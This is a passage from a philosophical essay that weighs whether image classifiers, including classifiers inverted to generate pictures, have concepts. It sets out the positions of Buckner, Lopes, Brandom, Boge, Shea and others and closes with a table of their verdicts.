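Locke's problem was how one idea could cover triangles of incompatible shapes. Hume's was how the mind comes up with suitable examples, since someone who pictured only equilateral triangles might conclude that every triangle has three equal sides. Buckner argues that a single process, which he calls transformational abstraction, solves both problems when run in two directions.

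A chair seen from the front has little in common, pixel by pixel, with the same chair seen from behind. Differences in position, size and rotation cause this problem for nearly every kind of object, and engineers call them nuisance variables. A network has to turn pictures into representations in which a cat seen from the front is closer to a cat seen from behind than to a dog seen from the front. Buckner uses a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories start out like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball and each layer of the network flattens them a little more.

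Convolutional networks do this with two alternating operations. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. Pooling then keeps only the largest of the filter's outputs from each group of neighbouring positions. Suppose a picture is a row of five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs 1 wherever black changes to white.

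| Picture | Filter's output | After pooling in pairs | After pooling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 |

The first round of pooling removes the difference between the first two pictures. The second removes the differences among all three pictures with an edge, but still separates them from the one without. Pooling over several filters, each for a line at a different slant, makes the network less sensitive to rotation in the same way. Later layers repeat the process with corners, shapes and parts of objects. Nobody has to define a chair, because training determines the filters and therefore which kinds of variation the network ignores.

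On this view, Locke's general idea of a triangle is a region in the network's space of representations. Every triangle corresponds to a point in the region, but the region as a whole has no particular angles, which gives a meaning to Locke's claim that the idea is "all and none" of the different kinds of triangle. Buckner suggests that a picture of such a region would look something like Picasso's *L'Aficionado*, a jumble of bullfighting motifs in roughly the right places. Agüera y Arcas's inverted portrait, which shows several viewpoints at once, fits this description rather well.

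To answer Hume, the network would start from one point in the region and undo the transformations, restoring a particular size, slant and position. A different point would give a different triangle. Kant thought that producing particular triangles in this way required a rule, but Buckner thinks that transformations learned from experience could be enough.

Pooling makes this difficult because it throws information away. In the table, a final output of 1 fits at least three pictures, so the output alone doesn't determine which to draw. Buckner admits this, but he cites evidence that the late layers of a network keep more usable information about position and size than one would expect. He says engineers can fill the remaining gaps by adding an image prior, or by adding new layers and training them to generate images.

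The second remedy weakens his case. His main illustration, a set of chairs seen from many angles, comes from a network that engineers had trained to generate chairs. It shows that a network of this general type can produce examples, which is enough if the aim is to remove the magic from Hume's account, but it doesn't show that a network can produce them just by learning to recognise chairs. Engstrom and colleagues' robust classifiers, which came a year later, better support the idea that learning to recognise things is enough, because the search that inverted them used no learned image prior.

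Buckner also claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. He writes of "subjective category representations" and says he is not trying to show how a network could have concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which different people must be able to share and which have objective standards of correctness. His other main claim is that the networks and the mammalian visual cortex share a general mechanism. As evidence, he cites findings that networks and people rank typical examples by similarity in much the same order. These findings also give some support to the view that concepts are prototypes.

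Buckner sets adversarial examples aside as unnatural cases. He says a theory of grammar need not predict the extra mistakes people make when short of oxygen. Feather and colleagues' metamers make this defence harder to accept. Transformational abstraction means ignoring the right differences, and these researchers found networks ignoring differences that no person would ignore. Buckner can still say that the networks ignore the right differences among photographs, but then he has explained only how networks represent categories of photographs.

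### From a bell to food

In later work, Buckner relies on generators instead of reversed classifiers. Buckner's *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* discusses tasks that Fodor thought empiricists could not explain, including producing examples of abstract categories, fusing simple ideas into new ones such as a unicorn, and using simulated experience to make decisions in new situations. Hume had assigned all of these tasks to the imagination.

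Buckner proposes GANs, the type of generator that Bau and colleagues dissected, as a model of imagination. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and fills in details layer by layer to produce a picture of, for example, a cat that doesn't exist. Some directions in the space of these lists correspond to features such as rotation. Moving along the rotation direction turns the object, even into poses that were missing from the training pictures. The proposal is part of Buckner's larger defence of a moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). On this view, minds begin with general-purpose faculties but no inborn concepts. He proposes to test it by comparing systems that have knowledge programmed in with systems that have to learn it.

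Weiskopf objects in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* that this misses one of Fodor's problems. Suppose someone has heard a bell before every meal and now thinks of food whenever a bell rings. The thought of a bell doesn't itself contain a record of those meals, so Hume has to explain how past pairings can affect what comes to mind now. A GAN turns an abstract representation of bells into a picture of a bell, which doesn't explain the link to food.

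Weiskopf is right about GANs, but the objection doesn't extend to neural networks in general. Training changes a network's weights, and through those weights past pairings affect present processing. Weiskopf notes that Fodor described a solution of this sort, and that Fodor's complaint was about Hume's picture of the mind.

The dumbbell picture made by running the classifier in reverse includes an attached arm because the two were often paired. But a person who thinks of food on hearing a bell doesn't take the food to be part of the bell. The search added the arm because it helped raise the "dumbbell" score, and nothing in the picture marks the arm as a separate thing that tends to be nearby.

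### Lopes's regress

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of what these networks do but concludes that they can't have concepts. The argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used it against the empiricists.

A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. To form the concept RED, a learner has to single out the resemblance in colour. If similarity is all the learner has to go on, it can only observe that this resemblance is like earlier resemblances among red things. But those resemblances were also alike in many respects, so the learner has to single out the right one again, and so on without end. The regress would stop if the learner already had the idea of being the same in colour, but then the account would be circular, because the learning was supposed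 to explain that idea.

Lopes finds this reliance on similarity in the paper that introduced AlexNet. To examine what the network had learned, its designers measured the distance between the lists of 4,096 numbers that two pictures produce in a late layer. They took a small distance as a sign that the network treats the pictures as similar. Lopes insists that no similarity, however close, is identity, and that logic depends on identity. The argument "All red things are coloured, and this is red, so this is coloured" is valid only if "red" means exactly the same thing both times.

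Lopes therefore thinks that a system needs what W. V. O. Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification. This includes words for countable kinds of thing, negation, plurals, pronouns, "the same as", "all" and "some", or their equivalents in thought. Without it, a network represents only bundles of similarities. He borrows an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network learns to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. The network has a category of similar pictures but no representation of the one man who appears in them.

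A fairly good answer to the regress itself is that a network can respond to a respect in which two things are alike without first identifying it. The edge filter in the table outputs 1 when black changes to white because of its weights, without comparing the picture with anything else. Two pictures are alike in that respect if the filter responds to both, and no further explanation is needed. Lopes could reply that the labels guided the weights and came from people who already had the concept. That is true of ordinary classifiers, but not of networks that learn from pictures without labels.

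His argument about identity is stronger. An ordinary classifier cannot represent that the bird on the feeder is the one that was there this morning, or that there are two birds. Better accuracy on photographs would not change this, because the task doesn't require either. If having the concept BIRD includes being able to think of something as *a* bird, one individual among others, the classifier doesn't have the concept.

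Lopes considers the option of accepting the regress and rejecting the demand for identity. On that view, the success of networks shows that a good approximation to meaning is enough. He grants that their success justifies this view to some degree, "but I think only for a time", because the logical relations between concepts would still need explaining.

Lopes's own solution is a mind with two systems. Statistical learning produces a dog-like representation, and when this comes close enough to the real kind, it triggers a separate symbol, DOG, in a language of thought. This language is an inner code with a grammar, on which logic can operate. The weakness is that only the symbol counts as a concept, and learning doesn't explain where the symbol comes from. Lopes also applies his argument to every theory that builds concepts out of similarity. Someone who thinks that human concepts are prototypes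 will therefore see the argument as a reason to doubt that concepts need strict identity, since otherwise people wouldn't have them either.

### Brandom's parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also thinks having a concept takes more than sorting. In his view, applying a concept means making a claim that can serve as a reason for other claims and can need reasons itself. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort red things from others as reliably as a person does, but Brandom holds that it has no concept of red, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", implying "That's coloured", or ruling out "That's green". A classifier that outputs "bird" seems to be in the parrot's position.

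Running a classifier in reverse leaves it in the same position as the parrot. Suppose the trainer shows the parrot thousands of coloured cards, keeps the one that gets the loudest squawk, makes slightly altered copies of it and tries again. After enough rounds the trainer will have a brilliant red card. In a sense the parrot has helped to produce an example of red, but it only squawked, as before. A search through a classifier likewise uses responses that the network already had. If the resulting picture has a beak, a viewer may infer that birds have beaks, but the network has not made that inference.

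A defender of the network could answer that some inferences are already built into its states. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, sees evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, though he thinks our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited. A standard classifier also has a kind of incompatibility between labels built in, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher probability for "robin" leaves less for "sparrow".

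This is the wrong incompatibility, because the rule applies to labels for pictures, whereas the inference Brandom has in mind is about birds. A photograph can easily show both a robin and a sparrow, even though no single animal can be both. If the two scores are equal, neither category can get more than 50%, even with both birds in plain view.

Brandom's standard implies that infants and most animals have no concepts, since they can't give reasons for anything. He accepts this and distinguishes sentience, which animals have, from sapience, which requires reasons. Real parrots make this implication look harder to accept. Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied, could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape. Boge (2024) recounts in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that Alex could also do this with objects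 he had never seen.

The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels drew a less demanding criterion from these experiments. To have the concept of one colour, an animal must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as shapes, that it can combine with the colours. Alex meets this condition without having to give reasons. An ordinary classifier can't take the test, because it outputs the name of a category and can't answer "same colour, different shape". CLIP comes closer, because its picture embeddings record which colour belongs to which object, but it often fails to use this information when it matches pictures with texts.

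### Proxies for concepts

Boge's position lies between those of the enthusiasts and the sceptics. He uses a deliberately modest account of concepts as fairly stable, revisable and at least minimally meaningful representations that explain what people and animals can do. He doubts that current networks have even these, but he thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in some tasks but not in others.

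In statistics, a proxy stands in for something else, as a postcode may stand in for income in one calculation but not in another. Boge defines a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, as something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept would in every task in the set but fails to do so in some task outside it.

One of his examples comes from physics. Researchers trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and forced all the information through a layer with three main units. After training, one unit's activity tracked the pendulum's damping and another's tracked the spring constant. These are the two quantities a physicist would use, and nobody had given them to the network. The third unit was barely active. For predicting pendulums, the two active units do what the physicist's concepts do, but the network has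 nothing that connects damping with friction or heat.

Boge's evidence that such things are only proxies comes from networks' mistakes. Some of the units that Bau and colleagues found in a generator of bedroom pictures produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that if the network treats smudges as belonging in a bedroom as much as beds do, its "bed" units probably track patterns of pixels and have no meaning. This is not very convincing, because the smudges could come from a flaw in how the network produces pictures, just as a person with a leaky pen leaves blots on drawings of beds without thinking that beds have blots.

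His evidence about classifiers is better. When researchers add simulated snow to photographs, heavier snow isn't generally more likely to cause mistakes, even though it hides more of the object. So how hard a picture is for the network depends on something other than how much of the object is visible.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for the network having alien concepts, but Boge finds the idea contrived. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive because of a tiny bit of make-up, we wouldn't explain this by saying the officer had alien concepts. But Boge also mentions experiments in which people could predict the wrong labels that networks give to adversarial pictures, so the cues the networks use can't all be alien.

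A more serious problem is how little it takes to have a proxy. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has one for PERSON. He says neural networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built in. Human concepts also fail outside some range of tasks. C.K., the patient with the head injury, could define and draw things that he couldn't recognise in a picture. If any such failure turned a concept into a proxy, few people would have concepts, so whether something is a concept or a proxy must depend on the kind of failure.

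Boge's best answer is what he calls plasticity. A biology student's concept of a gene keeps gaining connections to other ideas, whereas a network trained on one objective has little opportunity to add any. He expects the case for crediting networks with concepts to become much stronger as they learn from several kinds of input, so his verdict is provisional.

His definition is useful for inverted classifiers because it makes us list the tasks for which a state can stand in for a concept. A standard classifier's "bird" state can stand in for the concept when the task is to label ordinary photographs. A robust classifier's state is a better proxy because it can also guide a search towards a recognisable picture, but neither state helps predict whether a bird will fly away.

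### Shea's two kinds of computation

The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would work just as well if it were about robins flying or meerkats being skittish. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls this non-content-specific computation, because the same procedure is correct whatever the thoughts are about. Moving from seeing certain shapes and textures to thinking "that's a cat" is what Shea calls content-specific. This step is reliable only because things that look like that usually are cats, and it doesn't help identify trains or cherries.

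He argues that a trained image classifier is largely a collection of content-specific steps. Convolution doesn't change this. The network applies the same filter across the whole picture, but how it treats one pattern of edges is little guide to how it should treat another.

Human concepts take part in both kinds of computation, and Shea thinks this is why they are so useful. A glimpse of fur can bring the concept CAT to mind, and the same concept can be used directly in an argument about all cats. He also observes that content-specific steps run in both directions between perception and thought. Seeing a cat leads to the thought of one, and the thought of roast chestnuts can call up an image of them and their smell.

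Inversion goes from "bird" to a picture of a bird, much as a person goes from the thought of chestnuts to an image of them. Even if we give the network full credit for the picture, inversion adds a second content-specific step to the first and supplies no general reasoning. The only general procedure is the search program, which is outside the network.

Shea's claim concerns the overall patterns of activity in each layer, which is the level at which the network does the task it learned. He agrees that every individual unit performs the same sort of arithmetic whatever the picture shows. He says that whether the steps at the level of layers are content-specific is an empirical question, on which there was relatively little research when he wrote. The research he cites suggests that the steps are content-specific in image classifiers. In language models, by contrast, some components seem to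 do fairly general jobs, such as attending to whichever word is the object of the sentence.

Uselis and colleagues' networks may be another exception, because some of them learned to match colours with shapes in objects that were missing from their training. A rule that works for any colour and any shape is at least a step towards the general kind of computation. Shea's argument therefore counts more against ordinary classifiers than against neural networks in general, and he describes networks with an added memory that compute in both ways.

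### Models that see, read and act

Machery (2026), reviewing Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), writes that philosophical interest in concepts is picking up again after a 15-year lull. The book presents concepts as the point where general-purpose reasoning meets the special-purpose resources of the senses, movement, emotion and evaluation.

Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, applies the idea to language models. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there, imagine the hum of the bees and remember that it grows well facing south. Shea calls concepts "plug and play" devices because the thinker can plug LAVENDER into the senses and play out a scene. Fisher concludes that a model that handles only text lacks concepts because it has no senses to plug into. She leaves open whether it can reason abstractly.

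An image classifier has nearly the opposite deficiency, because it has a visual system but hardly anything to plug into it. A model that takes in both pictures and text could in principle have both parts, and neither Fisher's argument nor Shea's earlier one rules that out. It would then matter whether a single representation serves both parts or a language component merely receives the visual component's output. Wybitul and colleagues made pictures that produce much the same internal states in Gemma 3 as the matching words do. This suggests some sharing, but it doesn't show that the model reasons with the shared states.

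Another difficulty is where a network's standard of correctness comes from. A classifier's standard comes from whoever labelled its training pictures. Models that control robots may help with this difficulty. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer models that learn from images, language, the robot's own posture and its actions together. They argue that training keeps at least some of the internal states because these help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result.

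If such a robot reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on a photograph of one, its "cup" state was wrong regardless of how anyone had labeled the photograph. People still decide which results count as success, so the standard is not entirely the robot's own. But this standard concerns cups, whereas the classifier's concerned captions for pictures. None of this applies to an inverted classifier, which receives no information about what happens after it gives its answer.

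### The verdicts side by side

Otsuka (2026), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts theories of concepts into four approaches, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance, and treats each as a different mathematical perspective. This helps to explain why Buckner and Lopes can agree about pooling but disagree about concepts, since Buckner is interested in which differences a network ignores and Lopes in whether similarity can ever amount to identity.

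The verdicts below are for an ordinary image classifier that a separate program runs in reverse, except where the table mentions CLIP. Few of these theorists have discussed that exact case, so most of the verdicts come from applying their criteria to the experiments.

| Account | Does it have the concept BIRD? | The fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable unit of information (*Understanding AI from the Inside*) | Yes | It has internal states that recur across pictures of birds and affect its output |
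| Ability to sort | Yes for photographs, no for images in general | It labels most photographs correctly, but also labels as birds some images that people can't recognise |
| Prototype | Partly | Its scores depend on typical features, which can include the branch and the sky |
| Exemplars | Partly | Its training pictures shape its answers, but it merges them into one set of weights |
| Kant's schema, Barsalou's simulator | Partly | Its weights can guide a search to a recognisable bird, but the search and often the variety come from outside |
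| Buckner | Yes, for a category representation | Its late layers tolerate changes of pose, size and position |
| Boge | Partly, as a proxy | Its "bird" state does a concept's work in some tasks and fails in others |
| Newen and Bartels | No, though CLIP comes closer | It can't compare two things in one respect while they differ in another |
| Evans's generality constraint | No, and only partly for CLIP | It has no way to put "bird" and "horse" into a specified relation |
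| Brandom | No | Its output is never a reason for or against anything else |
| Lopes | No | It can't represent one bird as the same individual again, or as one of two |
| Shea | No | Its "bird" state takes part in recognition but not in general-purpose reasoning |
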